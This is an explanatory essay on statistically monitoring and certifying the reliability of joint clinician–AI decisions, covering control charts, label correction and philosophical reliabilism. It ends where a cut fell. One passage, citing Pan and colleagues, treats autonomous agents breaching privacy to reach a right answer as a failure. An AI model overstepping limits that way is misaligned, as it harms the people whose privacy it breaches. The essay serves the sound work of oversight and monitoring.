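Testing all the cases collected so far is less likely to cause a false alarm, because each week's test shares most of its data with the last. Even so, the chance of a false alarm is roughly 20% after 14 weekly tests and more than 25% after a year, and a hospital that never stopped testing would be certain to get one eventually.

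Running many tests at once has a similar effect. Luis and colleagues monitored how often two AI products reported each of many findings, such as a mass in the chest, with a false-alarm risk of about 5% for each chart. They got four signals but acknowledge that some may be due to chance, because they did not adjust for the number of charts.

### A cumulative-sum chart, step by step

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is meant for continuous use. According to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, hospitals often use it to monitor surgeons. The assessor first chooses an acceptable error rate, p₀, and a rate that would be worth detecting, p₁. The score starts at zero and changes after every case:

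new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + W)

W = ln(p₁ / p₀) if the decision was wrong

W = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) if it was right

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For error rates of 10% and 13%, each error adds 0.262 and each correct decision subtracts 0.034. In a week with 5 errors among 50 cases, the score falls by about 0.2, unless it reaches zero first. In a week with 8 errors among 50 cases, it rises by about 0.7. Because the score can't go below zero, a long run of good results can't produce a negative score that would hide a later decline.

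The assessor investigates when the score crosses a control limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. These averages are approximate:

| Control limit | Cases until a false alarm, if the error stays at 10% | Cases until detection, if it rises to 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 (24 weeks) | 270 (5 weeks) |
| 3 | 4,200 (85 weeks) | 470 (9 weeks) |
| 4 | 13,000 (5 years) | 680 (14 weeks) |

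With a limit of 4, the chart takes about as long to detect the rise as the single test of 670 cases, but the hospital can check the chart after every case and expect only one false alarm in five years. It would detect a rise to 20% in about three weeks. These are averages, so some declines will take much longer to detect.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, built such a chart for births. They calculated the usual rate of low Apgar scores, which indicate that a newborn is in poor condition, from deliveries between 2001 and 2004. They then monitored 2005 deliveries with a chart designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score. Women who had not given birth before had a separate chart, so that a change in their share of deliveries would not look like a change in care.

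A risk-adjusted chart works the same way but uses each case's own expected error rate as p₀. Suppose the expected rate is 5% for easy cases and 25% for hard ones, and the chart is designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds of error. An error then adds 0.38 to the score on an easy case but only 0.29 on a hard one. If the hospital simply gets more hard cases, more patients will get wrong decisions and an unadjusted chart would rise, but the risk-adjusted chart should not signal. The hospital needs both charts, because the risk-adjusted one shows whether the process has become worse at the same kind of case and the unadjusted one shows whether the overall error rate is still acceptable.

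### Tests that allow any number of looks

A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. An anytime-valid test limits the chance that this ever happens, however often the hospital looks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe one that raises an alarm when

lower bound on the average error since the start > upper bound on the baseline error + tolerance

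The lower bound allows for enough chance variation that it is likely to hold every time the data are checked, not just at one check chosen in advance.

This test averages over the whole period since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a decline that starts late. Suppose the joint error stays at 10% for a year, then rises to 13%, and the tolerance is 1 percentage point. The average passes 11% only after another 26 weeks, so even a hospital that learned every outcome immediately would wait that long for an alarm. A CUSUM reacts faster to a late decline, which seems more useful for a process that has worked well for some time.

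Treatment can alter the outcomes used to check a model, and no test can make up for this. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes simulations in which greater trust among clinicians substantially delayed detection of a model's decline when the change affected high-risk patients, but made little difference in another scenario.

### Correcting machine labels with a few true ones

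Finding out whether a decision was right may require a specialist to review the patient's notes, which limits how many cases a hospital can label. A computer can make a cheap guess for every case, but the guesses may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of true labels to correct them:

estimated error = error rate by machine labels on all cases + (true error rate − error rate by machine labels) on the checked cases

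Suppose a machine labels 16% of 10,000 decisions as wrong. Specialists check another 500, chosen at random from the same period, and find that 13% were wrong, while the machine labels 15% of the same 500 as wrong. The machine's error rate is therefore about 2 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 16% − 2%, or 14%. If the machine and the specialists disagree on 30 of the 500 cases, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.15 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the specialists' labels alone. Without the machine labels, specialists would need to check about 850 decisions to get the same precision.

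The saving depends on how accurate the machine labels are. If 75 of the 500 were wrong, the correction would be so uncertain that the hospital would do better to ignore the machine labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore give machine labels less weight when they have matched the true labels poorly.

Their experiments suggest a modest benefit. In one, an image classifier's average error exceeded the tolerated level at step 600, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A third method, which used no true labels, raised no alarm. The researchers accepted up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that allowed only 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm. The experiments tested AI models alone, but the same calculation works for final decisions made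 by a person with AI.

The correction is valid only if the checked cases are a random sample of the cases under review. They must also be recent, because the machine that produces the labels can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which changing only the instructions of an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output, raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that corrected this year's machine labels with last year's checks could mistake such a change for a sharp drop in its own performance.

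To tell the two apart, Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest having the judge rescore a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases. They also want clinicians to review a random sample of the cases that the judge passed, without seeing its verdict. Clinicians who see the verdict may follow the judge's mistakes, just as radiologists follow a wrong suggestion.

### Checking some cases more often

The hospital can also choose which cases to check. Suppose that users overrode the AI in 800 of 10,000 cases and were wrong in 300 of them, and that 700 of the other 9,200 decisions were wrong too. The joint error is 10%. The hospital checks a random quarter of the overrides and a random twentieth of the rest:

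| | Cases checked | Errors found | Each stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 200 | 75 | 4 cases | 300 |
| Other decisions | 460 | 35 | 20 cases | 700 |

The weights give the correct total of 1,000 errors. Without them, 110 errors in 660 checks would look like an error rate of 17%. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 660 cases chosen at random, but the hospital has 200 checked overrides instead of about 53, which helps it work out why performance has changed.

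Every case must have some chance of being checked. If the hospital looked only at overrides, it would miss 700 of the 1,000 errors. It would also miss users' growing deference to the AI, because when a user stops correcting the AI, its errors end up in accepted decisions, which the hospital would not be checking.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines targeted checks with machine labels. The method checks a case more often when the machine's guess is less certain, and takes cost into account when choosing which of several models to use. On synthetic data and three healthcare tasks, at some budgets, it gave confidence intervals 10% to 40% narrower than a similar method with one model. Narrowing the intervals that much through extra checks alone would take about 1.2 to 2.8 times as many checks. But the method first needs a fully labelled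 set of cases to learn where the guesses are uncertain. Its intervals are also meant for a single analysis, so a hospital that recalculated them every week would get too many false alarms.

### Finding the cause

A rise in joint error doesn't show what went wrong. To narrow it down, the hospital can track the AI-alone error, the override rate (how often the final decision differs from the AI's answer), the accuracy of overrides and the joint error together. On yes-or-no questions, an override is right exactly when the AI is wrong, so the four are linked:

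joint error = AI-alone error + override rate × (1 − 2 × accuracy of overrides)

It also helps to run the current AI on a fixed set of old cases with known outcomes. In this invented example, the joint error rises from 10% to 13% for three different reasons:

| | Before | Harder cases | AI update | Users changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-alone error, new cases | 12% | 16% | 15% | 12% |
| AI-alone error, fixed old cases | 12% | 12% | 15% | 12% |
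| Override rate | 8% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Accuracy of overrides | 62.5% | 65% | 62.5% | 40% |
| Joint error | 10% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

If the cases have changed, the AI does worse on new cases but just as well on old ones. If the AI has changed, its answers to the old cases change too. An update can also lower the AI-alone error while the joint error rises, as in the earlier example of the doctor who had learned to trust the AI on elderly patients. If the users have changed, the AI does equally well on both sets of cases, but they override it at a different rate or with less success.

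A hospital that monitored only the AI would see a 12% error rate before and after the users changed, and would conclude that the process was still reliable. But users now correct only 20 of the AI's 120 mistakes per 1,000 cases, down from 50, and still add 30 of their own, so the joint error rate is 13%. Greater deference alone cannot explain this, because users who always accepted the AI's answer would have an error rate of 12%. The overrides now add more errors than they correct. The users may have lost skill, or new staff may be less experienced.

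Real cases will rarely match one column exactly, because several things can change at once. Labelled overrides also accumulate slowly. If the hospital labels 50 randomly chosen cases a week and the override rate is 8%, about four of them will be overrides. It needs about 90 labelled overrides to estimate their accuracy to within 10 percentage points, which takes about 23 weeks. Checking a larger share of overrides shortens this.

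If the hospital has people's first answers, it can also see whether they would have been right without the AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines this by comparing two groups that reviewed the same court matters, one with AI help and one without. It counts over-reliance when assisted people followed a wrong recommendation on something that unassisted people got right. Assisted people caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from following good advice than they lost from following bad advice. The hospital could repeat this kind of comparison occasionally to see whether people are catching fewer mistakes than before.

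### What hospitals monitor in practice

A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes more extensive monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, covering 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff track the number of runs, technical failures, changes in the images and, for four algorithms, whether radiologists accept the output, reject it or send it back for correction.

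Cook and colleagues used this monitoring to trace two problems without knowing any patient's outcome. One algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the system no longer sent them to the algorithm. For another algorithm, a control chart showed a sudden rise in radiologists' responses, caused by one new user who was responding to results he or she didn't need.

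None of these measures captures the joint error of the human and the AI. If a radiologist accepts a wrong output, that counts as normal use of the algorithm. For three algorithms, the clinic keeps the organ outlines that staff have corrected by hand, which show where the AI went wrong but not whether the corrections were right.

Luis and colleagues came closer to monitoring users, though in a simulation. Four readers at each of two trusts accepted or rejected the AI's output on 180 past X-rays over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust but rose from about 70% to a little over 80% at the other (p = 0.020). The researchers suggest in the abstract that this was growing automation bias, but they rightly add in the results that, without the true diagnoses, they can't rule out that readers had just learned when the AI was right. Individual readers also differed, with one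 agreeing more over time and another less, and none crossed the limits on their own chart. To find out which explanation is right, the trust would have to check a random sample of the outputs that readers accepted early and late in the study.

The birth chart from 2007 tracked the outcome of a whole process, so it would have shown a rise in low Apgar scores whether the cause was the staff, the equipment or the way they worked together. Hospitals could monitor decisions made with AI in the same way wherever they learn the outcomes soon enough to act on them.

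## What does a reliable process tell us about a single decision?

A hospital that monitors its joint error knows how often the process is wrong across many patients. Each patient wants to know how likely it is to be wrong about her. Suppose that a doctor and an AI have answered a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, and that the doctor always answered before she saw the AI's output:

| | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong | Error rate |
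|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI agree | 900 | 882 | 18 | 2% |
| Doctor and AI disagree | 100 | 68 | 32 | 32% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% |

The doctor and the AI then disagree about a new patient, who asks how likely the final decision is to be wrong. It would be better to tell her 32%, the error rate when the two disagree, than 5%, the error rate for the process as a whole. The 5% figure would be misleading because the doctor and the AI agreed in 90% of the cases behind it, and errors are less common when they agree. The hospital can see the disagreement when it makes the decision, so it doesn't need to know the outcome to put her in the 32% group.

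### Which group does the patient belong to?

The hospital knows more about her than that the doctor and the AI disagreed. It knows that the doctor kept her own answer, that the patient is over 70, and which scanner took the images. Each of these facts puts her in a smaller group:

| Group | Cases | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 4% to 6% |
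| Disagreement | 100 | 32 | 32% | 24% to 42% |
| Disagreement, doctor kept her answer | 60 | 12 | 20% | 12% to 32% |
| The same, patient over 70 | 15 | 6 | 40% | 20% to 64% |
| The same, same scanner | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 79% |

The patient belongs to all five groups, and her apparent risk goes up and down as the description gets more detailed. This is the reference-class problem, in which a case belongs to many groups with different error rates and the record alone doesn't determine which rate to use.

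The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. That rules out the last row, but whether it rules out the 15 patients over 70 depends on how much uncertainty the hospital will accept. The advice also fails when a case belongs to two groups and neither contains the other. If the process errs on 40% of disagreements about older patients and 15% of disagreements handled by senior doctors, and the record has no older patients with senior doctors, the advice doesn't determine which rate to use for an older patient with a senior doctor.

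Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the difficulty affects every account of probability that could guide decisions. He suggests treating probabilities as conditional from the start. The chance of an error given a disagreement can then have a definite value, even if the chance of an error in this patient's case, with no further description, does not. The hospital should therefore always state the group of cases along with the chance of error.

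### The same problem in the theory of knowledge

Philosophers face a version of this problem with reliabilism, which *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) describes as one of the leading theories of justification. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He meant a type of process, because a single run has no success rate.

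But every run of a process belongs to many types. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made this objection, the generality problem, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, a man looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. The process he used is both an instance of seeing and an instance of classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. These types may differ in reliability, so reliabilism does not determine whether his belief is justified until someone picks a type.

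A very broad type of process mixes easy cases with hard ones. A type that contains only one run is either 100% or 0% reliable, so every true belief would count as justified, even a lucky guess. Conee and Feldman therefore want the choice of type to be principled and to give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified.

One proposal, by Juan Comesaña, defines the type by the evidence on which someone bases the belief. This works quite well for the patient. If all she knows is that the clinic has given her a diagnosis, her belief results from trusting the clinic's diagnoses, which are right 95% of the time. Once she learns about the disagreement, her evidence changes, and so does the type. However, her evidence might also include her age and the doctor's name, and the proposal doesn't specify how common such a combination must be to have a meaningful success rate.

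James Beebe suggested dividing a process type until no further factor changes its success rate. But some combination of factors will nearly always separate the right answers from the wrong ones, which leads back to types that are 100% or 0% reliable.

Giving up reliabilism might not avoid the problem. On a competing view, a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong in similar circumstances. Timothy Williamson defends a version of this view, and according to Baker-Hytch, he concedes that he also has to say how similar the circumstances must be.

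### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied reliabilism to computer simulations. A simulation can take too many steps for anyone to check. If people had to check every step before believing the result, they could never be justified in believing it. Under computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it.

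Durán and Formanek borrow an espresso example from Goldman. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, the next cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's cup by luck. The next cup could still be bad.

In Goldman's theory, people can be justified without knowing that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

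- tests that the software solves its equations correctly and matches measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own

The methods behind these reasons must be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. Durán sorts the evidence for reliability into three kinds: how well the algorithm performs technically, how well it fits scientific practice in its field, and how the relevant communities scrutinise and accept it. To show why technical performance is not enough, he discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs, some showing people wanted by the police or convicted of crimes. The network seemed to tell criminals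 from other people by their faces, with a score of 0.954.

Durán interprets this as 95% accuracy, but the score is an area under the curve. It means that the network gave the criminal the higher rating in about 95% of comparisons between a criminal and a non-criminal. Durán argues that even an excellent score would not justify believing that a particular person is a criminal because of his face. About 40% of the photographs were of criminals, so they would also be the wrong reference class for someone from a population where criminals are much rarer. In that population, a far larger share of the people flagged would be innocent, as in the earlier example of a rarer condition.

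### When may a patient accept the pair's answer?

Ferrario and colleagues, who include Durán, extend the theory to people working with AI. They argue that a third party, such as a patient, manager or regulator, is justified in believing that the final answer is adequate when a reliable human–AI process produced it. The third party doesn't have to be able to check the answer, and the AI doesn't have to be reliable by itself.

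They illustrate this with Lloyd, who has forgotten his homework and asks Jack for help. Jack is the student who checks a chatbot's calculations against his textbook. Lloyd has some reason to accept what Jack and the chatbot produce because the two have regularly corrected each other's mistakes. His reason would be stronger if lecturers had tested the chatbot on this kind of mathematics.

Past complementarity is only evidence that the pair is reliable, and Lloyd cannot tell from it whether today's answer is one of their mistakes. Ferrario and colleagues hold that his justification comes from the general reliability of the process.

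They also describe the reasons that reliability provides as defeasible, meaning that new information can outweigh them. In the opening example, the process's 95% success rate gives the patient a good reason to accept the diagnosis before she hears about the disagreement. Afterwards, it gives her a much weaker reason, even though the process is just as reliable. But the theory has no rule for which new information should count, so the reference-class problem remains.

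### Is reliability a frequency or a tendency?

Suppose reliability is the share of cases that the process gets right. If only the 1,000 cases on record count, that share is exactly 95%, but this implies nothing about patient 1,001. To say something about her, a frequentist has to define reliability as the share over a much longer run of cases, of which the record is a sample. If the cases are independent and conditions stay the same, the error rate in that longer run is probably between 4% and 6%.

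The alternative is to call reliability a propensity, a tendency that the process has even when nobody is using it. Durán prefers this reading and quotes William Alston, who wrote that a reliable instrument "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". On this reading, the record is evidence of how strong the tendency is. A process with an 80% chance of being right each time will get all of its first ten cases right about 11% of the time, and it is still only 80% reliable after that start.

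The two readings also differ after a software update. The updated process has no frequency until somebody uses it, but it already has a tendency, which the hospital can try to judge from laboratory tests and what the developer changed. This is one reason Durán says reliability is more than a track record.

The hospital still has to choose a reference class if it interprets reliability as a tendency, even though a process could have a tendency to err on one particular patient. Many AI systems always give the same output for the same images, so such a system's tendency to err on this patient's images is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which. The hospital can get a figure like 32% only by placing the patient in a broader class, that of cases where the doctor and the AI disagree.

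Ferrario and colleagues do not choose between the two readings, and Durán and Formanek accept both. The choice makes little difference to the patient, because the hospital would estimate both from the same record.

### Over which cases should reliability count?

An AI can be reliable on the cases it usually gets and very unreliable on others. In *Strike (With) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on computer-generated vehicles in unusual positions. The classifiers misclassified about 97% of the possible poses, for example mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. If reliability meant being right about every possible input, hardly any AI would be reliable, and nobody could be justified in believing an AI's output.

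One reply is to count only cases with similar inputs and similar answers to the one at hand. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial software that classified people as male or female from photographs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but was wrong about as many as a third of darker-skinned women. A single error rate for all faces would have been too high for those men and far too low for those women. The answers "tumour" and "no tumour" can also have very different error rates, even when the same process produces them. To judge how well the process finds tumours, an assessor should look at the cases where it reported a tumour and those where it missed one.

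The assessor should not choose the range by looking at where the process succeeds. Jack Lyons gives the example of someone who multiplies numbers by adding them. This method gives the right answer for 2 × 2, so it is perfect over a range that contains only 2 × 2, but it does badly over a range that includes other small numbers. It is therefore safer to decide which cases count as similar before seeing the outcomes, although it's still unclear how similar they have to be.

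### The person who uses the answer, and what is at stake

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that the original theory attributes reliability to the computer alone, when a belief also depends on how someone interprets the output. In their example, a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A novice could take this to mean that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more careful. The novice's belief would then be unreliable and the other person's reliable, even though both saw the same output.

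The robot can also map radiation, but the map is designed for radiation from solid objects. A police officer who knows this has a reason to distrust the map in a contaminated laboratory, and that reason does not depend on any error rate.

Ferrario and colleagues answer much of this objection by including the person in the process. But the third party also has to interpret the output of that process. If a doctor says "we found nothing" and the patient hears "I don't have cancer", the patient's belief will be wrong more often than the doctor's statement, because the examination may not cover every kind of cancer.

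Schmidt and Blatt also complain that nobody has said how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. In the opening example, suppose the final decision is "no tumour" and a missed tumour is ten times as bad as having another test. The test is worthwhile if the decision has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the error rates in the table also hold for negative answers, a patient who is told the error rate is 5% should decline the test, and one who is told it is 32% should have it.

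Some philosophers deny that stakes affect justification. They would say that the patient's belief is equally justified whatever the consequences, and that the stakes only affect what she should do. Both views lead to the same choice about the test, and on both, calling a process "reliable" without giving a number leaves out what she needs to make that choice.

### Rare but serious errors

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes and tries to answer another objection, from Paul Humphreys. Suppose a face-recognition system with an excellent record of identifying suspects places an innocent person at a crime scene. This one error hardly changes the system's success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be bad enough for us to stop calling the system reliable.

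An assessor can answer part of this objection by choosing a loss that gives serious errors more weight. If 50 ordinary errors in 1,000 cases count as 1 each, the average loss is 0.05. One further error that counts as 100 raises it to 0.15. But this doesn't help before the serious error happens, because a record of 1,000 cases may easily contain no errors of a kind that occurs once in 5,000.

Durán replies that such errors occur when something that should have supported the system's reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. His example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation software tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight.

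Durán's reply seems right here, because the record from Ariane 4 belonged to a different reference class and engineers could have found this out before the launch. The reply is less helpful if a system makes a terrible mistake and investigators find that everyone followed good practice. People might then conclude that some safeguard must have been missing simply because the mistake happened.

### Can outsiders tell what went wrong?

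In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three problems for computational reliabilism. The theory has to explain how external facts about a system, such as its good reputation among experts, can justify believing a particular output. It may also need facts about how the system works internally. And it has to deal with how hard it is to understand errors in an opaque system.

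In reply to the same three points, Ferrario and colleagues say that a claim of reliability should rest on many kinds of evidence that others can challenge. They accept facts about the system's internal workings as evidence, though they often treat them as optional. They also count monitoring, the referral of difficult cases and control over updates as evidence, since these help people detect failures and act on them.

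Monitoring a process gives a good answer to a hospital that wants to improve it, but only a partial one to a patient. It can show that 32 of 100 disagreements ended badly, but not whether hers is one of them, and it may not reveal why the process failed. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who likewise worries that when deep learning gives a wrong result, people don't know whether the program, the method or a change in the environment is to blame.

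Knowing how a system works can help us judge a single decision. Durán mentions a classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by whether there was snow in the picture, a flaw its makers had produced deliberately through their choice of training pictures. Someone who knew only the overall error rate would have no particular reason to doubt the answer "wolf" for a husky in the snow, but someone who knew that the classifier relied on snow would put that picture in a group with a very high error rate.

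Schmidt and Blatt therefore think that the theory needs some transparency. They suggest that developers give independent certifiers a description of the system's main parts, how they work together and what problems the developers expect. Most patients couldn't use this description themselves, but a certifier could turn it into warnings about particular kinds of case.

### Why no guarantee covers every patient

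An average error rate of 5% does not determine the risk for any one patient. Every patient could have a 5% risk, or the process could be certain to fail 5% of patients and certain to be right about the rest. If each patient appears in the record once, with one right or wrong decision, the overall count is the same in both cases. Repeating a decision with other doctors would show how much doctors vary on that case, but not how well the process works for patients outside the record.

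A hospital might want a method that gives every patient an upper limit on the error rate for people exactly like her, and that is correct at least 95% of the time whatever the patients are like. Any such method is useless for most people. Suppose that one patient in a million is exactly like Anna. A record of 1,000 cases then has a 99.9% chance of containing nobody like her. Suppose also that the process is always right for people like Anna at one hospital and always wrong for them at a second, and that the hospitals are otherwise identical. A record with nobody like her can't show which hospital it came from, so the method has to treat Anna the same way at both. The only correct limit at the second hospital is 100%, so the method must nearly always give her a limit of 100% at the first hospital too, even though the process is never wrong for people like her there.

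With medical images, almost everyone is in Anna's position, because no two people's images are the same. Adding more cases would not help much, since the record would need about three million to have a 95% chance of including even one person exactly like her.

In *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) study this kind of limit for methods that predict a range for an outcome, such as a patient's length of stay. If the range had to contain the true outcome 95% of the time for every kind of individual, with no assumptions about how features and outcomes are distributed, it would generally have to be infinitely wide on average.

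They also consider a weaker demand, that the guarantee hold for every group above a certain size. There is a simple way to meet it, which is to make the average guarantee much stricter. If the overall error rate is α, then a group that makes up a share δ of all cases has an error rate of at most

α / δ

If the overall error rate is 5%, any group that makes up a tenth of patients has an error rate of at most 50%. To guarantee at most 5% in every such group, the hospital would need an overall error rate of 0.5%. Barber and colleagues show that, for predicted ranges, no method that avoids assumptions can do much better than this if its guarantee must hold for all such groups at once.

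A hospital can do better by assuming that similar patients have similar error rates, which lets it learn about Anna from people who resemble her. This assumption is often reasonable, but the hospital cannot confirm it for Anna from the record, and it is most likely to be wrong for an unusual patient. Philip Dawid reviews many definitions of one person's risk in *On Individual Risk* (2017) and also finds that the concept remains elusive.

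### What visible warning signs can achieve

Despite the mathematical limits, a hospital can measure error rates in a few large groups that it chooses in advance. The most useful groups are defined by warning signs that staff can see before the outcome is known, such as disagreement between the doctor and the AI, a blurred image, or a patient unlike those in the validation study. The hospital could then tell the patient that when the doctor and the AI disagreed, about a third of past decisions were wrong. This figure describes a group, but it is a far better basis for her decision than the overall error rate of 5%.

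One way to compare two sets of groups is to treat each group's error rate as a forecast and calculate the average squared error. In the opening example, telling everyone 5% gives

0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

Telling patients 2% or 32%, depending on whether the doctor and the AI agreed, gives

0.9 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.0394

This is a 17% improvement. Both sets of forecasts are correct on average for the patients who receive them, but patients learn more from the second. The hospital should compare the two on new cases, because splitting the old cases into smaller groups never makes the forecasts look worse on those cases, even if the groups differ only by chance.

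Ten yes-or-no warning signs divide cases into 1,024 possible groups, more than there are cases in the record. Even with disagreement as the only sign, the hospital needs about 330 disagreements, from about 3,300 cases, to estimate a 32% error rate to within 5 percentage points.

When a group has few cases, the hospital can estimate its error rate with the formula given earlier for combining a new site's results with the average from other sites. The process was wrong in 20% of disagreements in which the doctor kept her answer, but in 40% of the 15 such cases with patients over 70. If error rates in groups like these typically differ by about 10 points, the formula gives an estimate of about 30% for the older patients. The hospital has to judge how large that typical difference is.

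Warning signs can also be used to change the decision. The disagreements make up 10% of cases but contain 64% of the errors. If a second doctor reviews them, corrects 20 of the 32 mistakes and changes 4 right answers to wrong ones, the joint error rate falls from 5% to 3.4%. Reviewing the agreements would mean looking at 50 cases for each error instead of about three. The 18 errors on which the doctor and the AI agreed would therefore probably remain, and those patients would have no disagreement to warn them.

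A warning sign can also become less reliable when the protocol changes. Suppose the hospital starts showing the AI's answer first, and the doctor now agrees with it in 50 of the 100 cases where she would have disagreed. If the AI is wrong in half of these, agreement now covers 950 cases with 43 errors. The error rate when the two agree has risen from 2% to 4.5%, so if the hospital still tells those patients the rate is 2%, it is giving them less than half the real figure.

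## What must a reliability claim state, and what do regulators require?

Patients, managers and regulators often learn how reliable a process is from a single sentence, such as "clinicians with this tool are 90% accurate". They can't tell from it what counted as a mistake, who used the tool, or whether the supplier has since changed the software.

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the conditions under which the claim applies) and documented evidence. They write about AI systems in general, including agents that act on their own, so they also count unacceptable conduct, such as breaching someone's privacy to reach the right answer, as failure.

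They also count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. This is sensible, but it can make a process look more reliable than it is. If a clinic refers 20% of cases to a specialist and errs on 5% of the rest, "95% accurate" describes only the 80% it handled itself, and a clinic that referred every case would record no errors. A reliability claim must therefore include the referral rate.

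Pan and colleagues make such a claim about self-driving cars that four companies tested on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They define a failure as a disengagement, when the car leaves autonomous mode, and measure failures per mile. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Waymo drove many more miles, so its rate was lower, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.593 for Zoox.

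Waymo's rate also seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the corrected standard error of this trend is 1.6 percentage points, so the fall could easily be chance. The simplest calculation gives a standard error of 1.1, which makes the fall look almost significant, but it assumes less variation in the monthly counts than there was. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress.

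They acknowledge that counting disengagements as failures misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over. A test driver who became complacent and intervened less often could therefore make the car look more reliable. This weakness matters for any joint human–AI process.

### A complete claim about a joint process

The error rate of a human–AI process also depends on who uses the AI and under what protocol, so the claim has to describe both. Here is an invented version of the 90% claim, using the figures from the earlier example of 2,000 cases and 20 users:

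| Component | Complete claim |
|---|---|
| Task and cases | Deciding whether a wrist X-ray shows a fracture, for adults at two emergency departments |
| Failure | The final answer differs from that of two specialists who saw all scans from the next three months |
| Users | 20 doctors with at least a year's experience, 100 cases each |
| Protocol | The doctor answers, sees the AI's answer, then decides; no referrals |
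| AI version | 3.2, with the supplier's default cutoff |
| Period | January to June 2026 |
| Joint error | 10% of 2,000 cases |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 6.6% to 13.4%, allowing for differences between doctors |
| Missing outcomes | 20 further cases, which could put the joint error anywhere from 9.9% to 10.9% |
| Comparison | Doctors alone 14%, AI alone 12%; the pair's advantage over the AI is 2 points (−0.3 to 4.3) |
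| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or earlier if the AI, protocol, staff or patients change materially |

The accuracy is still 90%, but a manager can now see that the doctors may not be improving on the AI. The interval describes only these two departments, so a hospital elsewhere can see that its own error rate could be well outside it. A patient would want a separate figure for cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed, but the claim doesn't include one.

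### When the evidence expires

Pan and colleagues don't say which changes are material enough that old evidence no longer applies, but a hospital can often decide this in advance. Suppose it accepts a joint error of up to 15%. If the 20 missing cases in the table were all errors, the upper end of the interval would rise to about 14.3%, which is 0.7 percentage points below the hospital's limit.

As calculated earlier, an update raises the joint error by at most the share of answers it changes. The claim therefore still holds after an update that changes 0.5% of answers. An update that changes 5% could push the error over the limit, so the hospital would need new evidence before it could make the claim again. More labelled cases from more doctors would narrow the interval, and the claim would then hold after larger updates.

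Pan and colleagues mainly list changes that someone makes deliberately. Doctors can gradually defer more to the AI without any deliberate change, and nothing would then prompt a new test. The claim therefore also needs an end date. The hospital can renew the claim with recent labelled cases, and it has to judge how long each renewal should last by how fast its users and patients seem to change.

The expiry of reliability claims is much harder to manage when a system modifies itself. Pan and colleagues suggest treating every change the system keeps as a new version, testing it separately and comparing failures before and after the change. If the system changes weekly, a hospital could rarely collect enough outcomes for one version before the next replaced it.

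### A checklist in three families

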